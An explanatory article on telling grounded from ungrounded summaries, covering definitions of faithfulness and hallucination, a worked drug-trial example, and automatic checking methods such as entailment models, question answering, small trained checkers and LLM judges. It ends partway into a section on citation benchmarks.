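# Grounded and ungrounded summaries: how to tell whether a summary's details can be traced to its source

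## What does it mean for a summary to be grounded in its source?

Large language models, which are programs that learn from a vast body of text to produce more text, are commonly used to summarize documents such as news articles, medical records, contracts and meeting transcripts. Their summaries read smoothly, but a figure in one may come from the document, from the model's training or from a guess, and the sentence will look much the same in each case.

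The *source* is the document, or set of documents, that the summary has to report. A *claim* is a single statement in the summary that a reader can check against the source separately from the rest. The source *supports* a claim if a careful reader would agree that the claim follows from the source alone, and a summary is *grounded* if the source supports every claim in it. A summary is also *traceable* if a reader can match each claim to specific passages. In *ungrounded* or free-form generation, nothing ties a claim to a passage. The text may still be entirely correct, but a reader would have to check it from scratch to find out.

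Suppose a model receives this short, invented report of a drug trial:

- S1: A clinic enrolled 120 patients.
- S2: Sixty got a new drug and sixty got a placebo.
- S3: After eight weeks, 33 patients on the drug and 24 on the placebo reported less pain.
- S4: The authors say that the difference may be due to chance.
- S5: Two patients on the drug left the trial because of nausea.
- S6: The drug's maker paid for the trial.

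The model returns this summary:

> The clinic enrolled 120 patients. Thanks to the drug, 55% of those who took it reported less pain. Two patients on the drug left because of vomiting. Ibuprofen is a common painkiller.

The summary makes five claims in four sentences. The second sentence contains two of them: that 55% of those on the drug reported less pain (claim 2), and that the drug caused this (claim 3). The other sentences cover enrolment (claim 1), vomiting (claim 4) and ibuprofen (claim 5). Three of the five claims fail, though a hurried reader would probably accept them all.

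### When a source supports a claim

In logic, a passage *entails* a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is, as S1 entails claim 1. Few people read that strictly, though, and *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test that relies on ordinary judgement. A sentence *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, at some chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

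Before the test can be applied, the system has to supply *P* along with *s*, and *s* has to be clear once the surrounding conversation has filled in its pronouns. For example, "He was 25 years old" has to be expanded to "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out" before it can be tested. The expanded sentence passes against a passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the month of the album's release, even though the passage never gives his age when the album came out. Claim 2 passes in the same way. No sentence of the trial report contains "55%", but sixty patients were given the drug (S2) and 33 of them reported less pain (S3), and 33/60 = 0.55.

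In other respects, Rashkin and colleagues are strict. All of the text has to pass, and their annotators had to reject output with misleading wording, missing context or even a slightly altered detail. They also acknowledge that their generic hearer is an idealization. For example, a passage might give running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three named films. It supports the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes only if the hearer knows that those films make up the trilogy.

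In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) object that a yes-or-no label hides whether a statement quotes the source, paraphrases it, deduces something from it or relies on an unstated assumption. For example, "An animal sat on the mat" follows from "The cat sat on the mat" only if the reader assumes that cats are animals. Claim 2 also relies on an unstated assumption, because its total of sixty includes the two patients who left (S5). Without them the share is 33 of 58, or 57%. Someone who relied on the figure might want to know that, but the label "supported" doesn't show it.

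### Faithful and factual

A claim is *faithful* if it agrees with the source and *factual* if it agrees with the world, and it can be one without the other. Claim 5 is factual but unfaithful, because ibuprofen is a common painkiller but nothing in S1 to S6 bears on that. If the clinic miscounted and really enrolled 118 people, Claim 1 would be false but still faithful, because the source supports it. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of model-written summaries with errors marked by hand, gives a starker example, in which a summary stating that water is odorless contains an error because the passage states that water has a smell.

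Checking whether a summary is faithful to its source cannot show whether the source is reliable. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the source's truth out of their test and treat its quality as something to measure separately.

The popular word *hallucination* blurs the difference between unsupported and false text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the input sentence. In summarization it came to mean text that the document does not support, and many people now use it for any fluent falsehood. In the paper's example, a model receives a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination, while a researcher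 who studies general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to state which "world" the output has to match and which authority takes priority in a conflict. For a summary, the source usually takes priority.

### Three properties under one word

People call a text "grounded" when the source supports it, when each claim cites a passage, or when the model used the cited passage to write the claim. Giving a model the document guarantees none of these. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) contrasts "best-effort" grounding, where evidence informs the writing but individual claims may lack support, with "hard" grounding, where the system must support, cite, revise or withhold each claim.

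Matching claims to the passages that support them is *attribution*, and the visible pointer to a passage is a *citation*. A citation may be wrong, as it would be if the summary cited S5 for the vomiting. Even a correct citation may point to a passage the model didn't use. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is Germany's capital can give that answer first and then cite a passage that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that the output is identical to that of a model that used the passage. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) studies the same problem. Both papers call a citation "faithful" only if the model drew on the passage, so they use the word to describe how the answer was produced rather than whether it agrees with the source. A summary is grounded if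 the source supports every claim in it, however the model produced it, though the process matters more when deciding how far to trust the model's next summary.

### Copied sentences and new wording

An *extractive* summary consists of sentences copied from the source. An *abstractive* summary rewords the content, as people mostly do and as language models do by default. A copied sentence cannot contain a wrong name or verb unless the source does too, so a system that copied S5 could not have produced "vomiting". When a system rewords the content, any name, number, verb or "may" can differ from the source.

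Summaries that copy their text from the source can also misrepresent it. For *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems made from 100 news articles, and 30% had at least one problem. One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, that they leave their trash behind, and that "that's why" an Indian army team planned a clean-up. One system dropped the sentence about trash, so its summary suggested that the team was going because climbers fail. The study defined problems broadly, and most were milder than this, such as a "he" or a "but" with nothing to refer back to. Only wrong references (3.9% of summaries) and false connections (1.1%) made a summary state something that its source did not entail.

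In practice, the difference between the two kinds is a matter of degree. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) uses a crude measure, the share of a summary's words that also occur in its article, on 50 articles from each of two news collections. The share was 61% for one-sentence summaries by BBC journalists and 83% for the human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories. It was 97% for summaries by one model trained on the CNN and Daily Mail collection.

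A text can seem faithful to its source largely because some of it is copied. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) examined long answers that models wrote from retrieved passages, and compared the copied sentences with those the models worded themselves. According to a *checker*, a program that decides whether a passage supports a claim, the models' own sentences lacked support 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as the copied ones. Human labels on one collection of answers show a wider gap, with 12.2% of the models' own sentences unsupported, against 1.9% of the copied ones. A high share of supported sentences may therefore reveal little about how reliable a model is when it uses its own words.

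### Contradicted details and added details

New wording can introduce two kinds of error, and *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gave them the names still in use. An *intrinsic* error misrepresents material from the source, usually in a way that the source contradicts. An *extrinsic* error adds material that the source does not contain. One article in the paper reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as the likely rival. One model wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic error. Another called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because the article contains no Nigel.

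Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and had three annotators judge five one-sentence summaries of each, four written by neural models and one by a BBC journalist. Depending on the model, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained something the article did not support, as did 77% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists had written their sentences as introductions to the articles and drew freely on what they knew, such as the year of an election. They made far fewer intrinsic errors than the models (7% of summaries against 17% to 20%), and the study presumed their additions were true without testing them. Over 90% of the models' extrinsic additions were wrong. Those models have long since been replaced, but the label "extrinsic" still covers both a reporter's background knowledge and a model's invention.

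Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions that improve a summary. Later researchers defined "extrinsic" in different ways. Bao and colleagues call an unsupported addition extrinsic only if it is also not factual. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, uses the word only for output that conflicts with the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences in scores across such benchmarks partly reflect differences in definitions.

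### Between supported and unsupported

Even expert readers disagree about some claims, and Bao and colleagues put these in two classes. A *benign* error clearly goes beyond the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or even welcome it, as when the passage has "President Biden" and the summary has "Joe Biden". A case is *questionable* if readers may disagree about whether it is an error, as when a train 2 hours 45 minutes late becomes "almost 3 hours" late. Everything else that is clearly wrong is *unwanted*. The annotators agreed fairly well on which summaries were clean and which had unwanted errors (0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). With "questionable" as a third class and "benign" counted as clean, agreement fell to 0.58, even after they had discussed their differences.

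Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, find these classes too vague to apply consistently, and put logic in their place. Let *D* be the document, *E* outside knowledge that does not conflict with it, and *s* a sentence of the summary. Write ⊨ for "entails". Then *s* is

- supported if *D* ⊨ *s*;
- contradicting if *D* ⊨ not-*s*;
- "Out-Dependent" if *D* alone does not entail *s* but *D* and *E* together do;
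- fabricated if none of these holds.

An article on the golfer Jack Nicklaus mentions six green jackets, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers can confirm this only if they know that a green jacket stands for a Masters win, so the sentence is Out-Dependent. Of the 2,044 summary sentences that Ding and colleagues labelled, 9% were Out-Dependent and about 15% contradicted the source or were fabricated. Counting the Out-Dependent sentences as errors raises the error rate from about 15% to 24%.

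The trial summary comes out as follows.

| Claim | Does the source support it? | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The clinic enrolled 120 patients | Yes (S1) | None |
| 2. 55% of those on the drug reported less pain | Yes (S2 and S3, with a division) | None |
| 3. The drug caused this | No (S4 leaves chance open) | Overstatement, intrinsic |
| 4. Two patients on the drug left because of vomiting | No (S5 gives nausea) | Contradicted detail, intrinsic |
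| 5. Ibuprofen is a common painkiller | No (the source has nothing on ibuprofen) | Added detail, extrinsic but true |

Claim 3 is the hardest to classify. Strictly, the source neither entails nor contradicts the claim that the drug worked, so Ding and colleagues would have to call it fabricated. Under the older definition it is intrinsic, because it misreports how certain the trial's result is. It is fairly clearly an error under either label. Liu and colleagues insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and Bao and colleagues count changing "the Earth was believed flat" to "the Earth was flat" as an unwanted error.

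Claim 5 fits the benign class in that it is true, but readers may not want it in the summary. A sentence about ibuprofen at the end of a summary of a drug trial could make them think ibuprofen was the drug being tested.

Even claim 2 could mislead a reader, because the summary leaves out the placebo group, in which 24 of 60 patients, or 40%, also reported less pain. Without that number, 55% looks far more impressive than it is. Zhang and colleagues have a class for summaries that mislead by selection even though the source entails every word, and annotators who followed Rashkin and colleagues strictly might reject the claim for missing context. Researchers usually treat omission, however, as a matter of *coverage*, the share of the source's important content that a summary conveys. The summary also falls short on coverage because it omits who paid for the trial (S6). Researchers also distinguish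 *specificity*, the extent to which a summary gives particular names, numbers and events. S3 fully supports the sentence "Some patients on the drug reported less pain", which would pass any check of faithfulness but is almost useless to a doctor.

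## How is a summary checked claim by claim against its source?

A careful reader can check the five claims of the drug-trial summary in a few minutes, because the source is only six sentences long. Checking a thousand summaries of long reports takes software, and most of that software follows the same four steps:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Find the passages of the source that bear on each claim.
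3. Decide whether those passages support the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Mistakes can happen at every step. Even when every verdict is right, the score depends on what counts as one claim and on the rule for combining the verdicts.

### Why counting shared words does not work

For many years researchers scored summaries mostly by counting words. The usual measure, ROUGE, dates from 2004 and compares a summary with a *reference*, which is a summary of the same document written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words. If the texts contain *a* and *b* such units and share *c* of them, the score is 2*c*/(*a* + *b*), which is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no units in common.

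Adding one word can reverse a sentence's meaning but barely change its ROUGE score. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) compares "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" with "I am not writing my paper in Vancouver". The sentences have seven and eight words and share seven, so ROUGE-1 is 14/15, or 0.93. ROUGE-2 is 10/13, or 0.77.

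Comparing the summary with its source instead of a reference doesn't solve the problem. The false claim that two patients left because of vomiting shares eight of its nine words with S5. The correct claim that 55% of those who took the drug reported less pain shares only three of its nine words ("reported less pain") with S3. Counting shared words would therefore rank the false claim well above the true one.

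Later measures such as BERTScore compare meanings. They use a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that words with related meanings get similar numbers. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, point out that two sentences on the same subject can score as highly similar even if they state different facts. For example, a summary that says "vomiting" where the source says "nausea" could easily score well.

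Wang and colleagues measured how closely such scores followed human judgements of whether a summary agreed with its article. On 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories, the correlation was 0.18 for ROUGE-2 and 0.28 for BERTScore, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlations were 0.09 and 0.03 on 239 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and these summaries reworded their sources much more. Malin and colleagues note that word-overlap scores remain popular, probably because they take very little computation.

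### Splitting the summary into claims

The simplest unit to check is the sentence, but the source may support only part of a sentence. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example from a summary of an interview about airlines. One sentence reports that some airlines consider weather and labour problems to be beyond their control, and that experts disagree. It makes four claims, one about each party's view of each problem. The expert in the interview disputes the airlines' excuse about labour but accepts the one about weather, so the claim that experts disagree about weather has no support.

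A language model usually splits the summary's sentences into individual facts. The prompt that Tang and colleagues adapted from earlier work asks for these facts and includes six worked examples. Two of them show how this can go wrong. In one, a parkway opened after "almost two decades" of community requests, but the list of facts has only "two decades". In the other, one of the facts is "The most significant of these is in Germany", which can't be checked without knowing what "these" are.

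Losing a qualification is more dangerous than losing context, because the checker then judges a claim the summary never made. Lost context is easier to repair. Given the surrounding text in a second prompt, a model can rewrite the claim so that it stands alone, a step called *decontextualization*. In the drug-trial summary, "The drug caused this" would become "The drug caused 55% of those who took it to report less pain". When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 do this for seven collections of claims, it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the collection.

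The rewriting did not make the verdicts more accurate. Tang and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4 scored 75.3% with and without the rewriting, and several smaller checkers did slightly worse with it. Tang and colleagues suspect that models can often infer what a pronoun refers to when the passage they are given is about the same thing. They still expect the step to matter when software has to search for the passage first, since a search for "it" will find nothing useful.

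Splitting sentences into smaller claims made little difference to accuracy either. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points and that of AlignScore (a checker described below) by 1.1, while the paper's own best model fell by 1.4. In this test, a sentence passed only if all its claims passed, so every extra claim was another chance for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it would wrongly reject about 19% of fully supported four-claim sentences (1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185). Splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four. The main benefit of splitting is showing the reader which part of a sentence failed.

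There is also no fixed rule for how finely to split a summary into claims. Tang and colleagues' examples include a sentence about Germany's Yazidi community that names seven towns. In the prompt for splitting sentences, it becomes three facts, one of which lists all the towns. In the prompt for merging facts back into sentences, it corresponds to nine, including one for each town. If a summary got one town wrong, two of three facts would be supported under the coarse split (0.67) and eight of nine under the fine one (0.89).

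### Finding the passages

A fact-checker working from the open web has to search for evidence. Looking for relevant passages can also help when checking a summary against a known source, because some checkers do badly when given a whole document at once. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) gave a model a document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support. The model put the probability that the document entailed the summary at 0.91. When they compared the texts sentence by sentence, the same model gave the last sentence no more than 0.04.

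Small passages cause a different problem, because the evidence for a claim may be spread over several of them. Claim 2 of the drug-trial summary, for example, needs both S2 and S3. Tang and colleagues give a similar example about a stadium in Tijuana. According to one sentence, renovations doubled the seating, and according to the next, the stadium used to hold 1,500 people. To confirm the claim that it holds 3,000, the checker has to combine the two sentences and do the multiplication.

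The best passage length depends on the checker. One model that Laban and colleagues tested was trained only on a standard collection of sentence pairs. Its balanced accuracy was 56.4% with whole texts, 70.3% with single sentences and 71.2% with pairs of source sentences. A model with more varied training scored 72.1% with both whole texts and single sentences. The need for very short passages was therefore partly due to a weakness of the older models.

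### Entailment models

In *Trust but Verify*, Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025) review more than 40 studies on evaluating faithfulness and sort the automatic methods into those based on entailment, question answering, graphs and large language models. Graph methods convert each text into a network of concepts and relations, then compare the networks. Malin and colleagues note that these methods require a lot of computation and fail when the conversion fails. Most research has focused on the other methods and on small models trained specifically for this task.

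An entailment model receives two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a summary, the software takes the premise from the source and the hypothesis from the summary.

SummaC, the method of Laban and colleagues, estimates the probability that each source sentence entails each summary sentence. For a source of *M* sentences and a summary of *N*, this gives an *M* × *N* table, where *E*ᵢⱼ is the probability for source sentence *i* and summary sentence *j*. The table below is for the document with the unsupported last sentence.

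| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in column** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

SummaC keeps the highest value in each column, since one good source sentence is enough to support a summary sentence. It then averages over the summary:

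score = (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ

This gives (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.67. Without the third sentence, the score would be 0.985.

Laban and colleagues tried the minimum, mean and maximum for combining scores across source sentences and across summary sentences. Taking the maximum over source sentences and then the mean over summary sentences gave the best balanced accuracy, 72.1%. Replacing the mean with the minimum gave 68.8%. Replacing the maximum with the mean lowered accuracy more, to 62.8%, as one would expect, because most source sentences are unrelated to any given claim.

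One unusually high probability can determine a column's result even if it is a mistake. A second version of SummaC therefore uses all the values in each column. It counts how many probabilities fall into each of 50 bins and combines the counts using weights learned from 10,000 artificial examples. Balanced accuracy rose to 74.4%, but it is harder to tell which source sentence led to a verdict.

Neither version can handle claim 2 of the drug trial properly. S2 and S3 don't entail it individually, so even a flawless entailment model would fill the claim's column with low values. AlignScore, a checker from 2023, reduces this problem by using longer passages. It cuts the source into chunks of about 350 words, breaking only at the ends of sentences, and scores each summary sentence against each chunk. It then takes the maximum over chunks and the mean over sentences, as SummaC does. The whole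 trial report would fit into one chunk, so the model would at least receive S2 and S3 together. Evidence from opposite ends of a long report would still fall into different chunks.

AlignScore was also trained on far more data, 4.7 million examples from tasks that included entailment, question answering and fact verification. On Tang and colleagues' benchmark, it scored 70.4%, the highest of the older specialized checkers, while SummaC's two versions scored 67.9% and 62.1%.

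### Question answering

Another approach is to ask the same questions of the summary and the source and see whether the answers match. Wang and colleagues built a method called QAGS on this idea:

1. Pick out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
2. Have a model write questions that those phrases would answer, and keep the 20 most probable.
3. Have a second model answer each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
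4. Score each pair of answers by the words they share, and average the scores.

One example is a summary of a rugby report. The answer to "Who scored their first try of the season?" is Kevin Sinfield in the summary and Joel Moon in the article. The answer to "Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time?" is Ryan Hall in the summary, but the article has no answer, because the referee sent Hall to the sin-bin. The answer to a third question, about the length of an unbeaten run, is "six matches" in both. The three pairs of answers score 0, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.33, and a reader can see from the questions what is wrong.

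QAGS correlated with human judgements much more strongly than ROUGE did on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, at 0.55, but its correlation on the BBC summaries was only 0.17. With five questions instead of 20, the CNN and Daily Mail correlation fell to 0.42. The method depends on two models, and Malin and colleagues warn that a vague question or a wrong answer from either can distort the result. It is also slow, as Laban and colleagues timed two similar systems at 23 and 34 documents a minute, compared with more than 430 for SummaC.

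QAGS can only copy its answers from the text, so it cannot do arithmetic. If the question is what share of patients on the drug reported less pain, QAGS would find "55%" in the summary and perhaps "33 patients" in the source, and count a correct claim as an error.

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) rebuilds the method around large language models and uses it in both directions. To measure *coverage*, a model writes six to 12 questions about the key points of the source and tries to answer them from the summary alone. If the summary lacks the information, it must return "UNANSWERABLE". The coverage score is the share of questions it could answer.

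Suppose there were six questions about the drug trial: how many patients enrolled, how many on the drug had less pain, how many on the placebo had less pain, why two patients left, how many weeks passed before patients reported on their pain, and who paid for the trial. The summary gives answers to three of them (how many enrolled, how many on the drug had less pain, and why two patients left), so coverage would be 3/6, or 0.50. Its answer about why the two patients left is wrong, but that doesn't affect the coverage score.

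Wrong answers are the business of the *consistency* score. Here a model writes four to 10 questions from the summary, together with the summary's answers, and then answers the same questions from the source. Let *s*ᵢ be the similarity of the two answers to question *i*, between 0 and 1, and let *m* be the number of questions. The score is

consistency = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ · [*s*ᵢ > 0.6]

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so that answers with little in common count for nothing. Nguyen and colleagues compared three measures of similarity, and ROUGE-1 gave the steadiest results. Counting shared words works much better on two short answers to one question than on two whole summaries, although it would still treat "55%" and "33 of 60" as different.

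The software also uses the answers to revise the summary. If coverage is too low, it gives the unanswered questions to a language model and tells it to address them. If coverage is high enough but consistency is too low, it gives the model the questions whose answers disagreed, along with the correct answers from the source. The model rewrites the summary and the software scores it again, repeating the process until both scores are high enough or it reaches a set number of rounds.

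The average consistency score rose from 0.58 to 0.86 among patent summaries that started with low scores, but only from 0.82 to 0.88 among all patent summaries. The larger gain is probably partly due to chance, since a group chosen for its low scores will tend to score higher the second time even without corrections. The scores also came from the same question-answering module that had supplied the corrections, so a summary could improve on the module's questions without improving elsewhere. In a separate test of the questions, human evaluators found that only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should address.

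For scientific papers from arXiv, revising all the summaries raised coverage from 0.53 to 0.59 but lowered consistency from 0.78 to 0.73. The material that the model added to fill gaps seems to have introduced new errors. Nguyen and colleagues now suggest repairing consistency before coverage, the reverse of the order they used.

On five of the seven collections tested, LongSumEval followed human ratings of consistency more closely than three earlier question-answering methods did. But those three methods date from 2019 to 2021, so the comparison doesn't show how LongSumEval would fare against a trained checker or a current language model asked only for a verdict.

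### Small trained checkers

A small model can learn to check claims if it has enough good examples. Tang and colleagues wanted examples that required checking every part of a claim against more than one sentence of the source, and had GPT-4 write most of them.

One of their two procedures starts from a claim. A model splits the claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. GPT-4 then writes a short article from all the sentences, and this article supports the claim. To get an article that doesn't support it, GPT-4 rewrites the article without one of the sentences. The Tijuana stadium example comes from this procedure. One version of the article omits the renovation, so nothing in it supports a capacity of 3,000, although the text looks much the same.

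The other procedure starts from real news articles. GPT-4 summarizes a section in one sentence, and the software then removes the section's sentences one at a time. After each removal, GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary sentence still have support. This trains the small model to detect when a necessary sentence is missing from otherwise realistic text.

The two procedures produced about 14,000 artificial examples, to which the authors added 21,000 from an existing entailment collection. When three of the authors checked a sample of 80, they agreed with about four labels in five. Despite the imperfect labels, adding the artificial examples raised the balanced accuracy of the best model, MiniCheck-FT5, from 59.9% to 74.7%. The model had 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

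MiniCheck-FT5 reads the source in chunks of about 500 words, returns a number between 0 and 1 for each chunk, and keeps the highest. A number above 0.5 counts as support. It gives no reasons, so a user who wants to know what is wrong with a sentence has to split it and check the parts.

In 2024 MiniCheck-FT5 was almost as accurate as GPT-4 (75.3%), the best of the large models in the comparison. Checking the benchmark's roughly 13,000 claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4. The ranking is now of historical interest, but the difference in cost still explains why people train small checkers. A text of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 separate facts, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls to a model. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) used a later version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (about seven billion parameters), to score most of their summaries in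 *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* because it was nearly as accurate as GPT-4o and much cheaper.

### LLM judges

An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose model that needs no special training. It receives the source, the claim and an instruction, and replies with a verdict. Tang and colleagues used the same prompt for all eight large models they tested. The prompt included the document, the claim and a definition of a consistent claim as one where "all information presented in the claim is substantiated by the document", and the models were told to answer "yes" or "no". Other researchers ask the model for one of the three entailment labels or for a rating from 1 to 5.

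The definition in the prompt matters because a large model's training data includes many facts that aren't in the source. Without the definition, a judge might accept the claim that ibuprofen is a common painkiller simply because it is true. A judge can also handle some steps that other checkers can't, such as reading S2 and S3 together and dividing 33 by 60, although it may make a mistake.

A judge can check all the claims in a summary at once. Tang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a whole summary with numbered sentences and asked for a "yes" or "no" for each number. Accuracy was about the same as when GPT-4 judged one sentence at a time (72.3% against 71.4% on summaries of interviews, and 79.7% against 79.9% on summaries of council meetings). The cost fell from $16.70 to $6.72 because the model read each document only once.

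In their review, Malin and colleagues found that language models used as evaluators commonly correlated most strongly with human judgement. Lamsiyah and colleagues list problems with the field in general, including poor agreement with human judgement, limited robustness and trouble with complex summaries.

### Combining the verdicts

If a perfect checker accepts claims 1 and 2 of the drug-trial summary but no others, only the first sentence passes as a whole, because the second also contains claim 3. These verdicts can produce three different scores.

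| Unit | Rule | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Mean | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Sentence | Mean | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Whole summary | All or nothing | 0 of 1 | 0 |

These scores also depend on how the text is divided. If the writer joined the first two sentences with "and", the summary would make the same claims in three sentences, none of them fully supported, and its sentence score would drop from 0.25 to 0. If the splitting model divided the first claim into "The clinic enrolled patients" and "There were 120 of them", three of six claims would have support and the claim score would rise to 0.50. A score of 0.40 therefore means little unless the person reporting it also states the unit, the rule and how finely the software split the text.

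A mean also gives every claim the same weight. The stray remark about ibuprofen lowers the summary's score as much as the claim that the drug worked, though only the second could mislead a patient.

All-or-nothing scoring suits a reader who cannot tolerate a single unsupported claim. For checkers that return probabilities, the equivalent is the lowest sentence score, which would be 0.04 in Laban and colleagues' example, where the mean was 0.67. All-or-nothing scoring penalizes long summaries. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being supported, a summary with ten claims would pass 82% of the time and one with fifty claims only 36% of the time. The mean is usually more informative for comparing summaries of different lengths.

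A checker's probability also has to be converted into a yes or a no, and the choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of checker. Laban and colleagues used labelled examples to pick a separate threshold for each collection of summaries. Tang and colleagues tested a threshold at the middle of the scale, as a user without labelled examples might choose. With this threshold, the balanced accuracy of SummaC's second version fell from 71.3% to 62.1%, while MiniCheck-FT5 lost only 0.4 points.

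### Merging scores over long inputs

When the source consists of several documents or sections, the software has to combine scores across them as well as across the sentences of the summary. Wan and colleagues tested ways of doing this on eight collections of summaries that people had judged, with average source lengths from about 770 to 7,600 words. They scored each summary sentence against each document or section, took the minimum, mean or maximum of those scores, and then averaged the results over the summary's sentences. They also had GPT-4o judge the summaries with the whole source as input.

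| Merging over documents | GPT-4o | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 57.8% | 56.5% |
| Mean | 59.9% | 58.1% |
| Maximum | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| No merging (whole source at once) | 64.1% | not tested |

The figures are balanced accuracies, on which guessing scores 50%, so all of them are closer to guessing than to a perfect score. Taking the maximum works best for the same reason as in SummaC. If a summary has five sentences and each correctly reports something from a different one of five documents, the maximum gives a score of 1. The mean gives 0.2, because four of the five documents are irrelevant to each sentence, and the minimum gives 0.

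Showing GPT-4o everything at once was 0.8 points more accurate and cost less than half as much, but its verdicts then depended on the order of the documents. Wan and colleagues moved the documents most similar to the summary to the beginning, middle or end of the input. This should make no difference when the documents were in random order to begin with, but on one such collection of news summaries, balanced accuracy rose from 52.2% to as much as 60.0%. That collection has only 90 labelled summaries, so chance may account for part of the change. Across five collections, the average change was between 3 and 4 points for each of the three positions.

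Wan and colleagues therefore recommend checking each document separately, taking the maximum score over documents and then the mean over summary sentences. The case for the mean is weaker than for the maximum. When the maximum was taken over documents, replacing the mean over sentences with the minimum lowered GPT-4o's score by only 0.8 points and MiniCheck's by 1.0. With a smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, the minimum over sentences did better than the mean however the documents were merged, and the maximum was the worst of the three ways to merge them.

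Taking the maximum also brings back the problem of spread evidence on a larger scale. If a summary states that two newspapers disagree about the number of casualties, that sentence may not be supported by either report alone. On a collection built around conflicting news reports, GPT-4o scored 53.0% with the maximum and 57.4% when given all the reports together. For summaries that mostly compare their sources, it may be better to use all the documents together and accept the effect of their order.

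## What does a citation in a summary prove?

A summary that cites a passage for each claim saves readers a lot of searching for evidence in the source, if the citations are sound. A citation can be sound in three separate ways: the passage exists, it supports the claim, and the model relied on it when writing the claim. A simple text search can show whether the passage exists. Judging whether it supports the claim takes a checker or a careful reader. The finished text doesn't show whether the model relied on the passage, so testing that usually means running the model again with something changed.

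Reliance is the hardest of the three to establish, but it does not guarantee support. If the drug-trial summary cited S5 for its claim about vomiting, the model probably relied on S5 but misreported it. In the earlier Berlin example, the source supported the answer, but the model may not have relied on it.

### Existence

Early chatbots often invented their references. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) describes two tests of this. In one, the error rate fell from over 70% with GPT-3 to under 50% with GPT-4. In the other, four models fabricated over 80% of references in some categories of publication. The fabricated details included plausible authors, journals and document identifiers. Those models are old, but the paper also warns that connecting a model to a database of publications isn't enough, because the model can still garble a name or title when copying a search result.

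Citations are easier to check when a summary covers a single known document. If the citations are sentence numbers, software only has to check that each number is in range, so a citation of S9 would fail for a six-sentence report. If they are quotations, software can search the source for the exact words. A summary that quoted "left the trial because of vomiting" would fail because S5 has "nausea" instead.

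This test detects invented evidence but not misused evidence. For example, a summary could accurately quote the words "reported less pain" from S3 to support the claim that the drug caused the improvement.

### Support

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark in which models answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them sentence by sentence. ALCE's two citation scores, which later benchmarks have adapted, work equally well for summaries.

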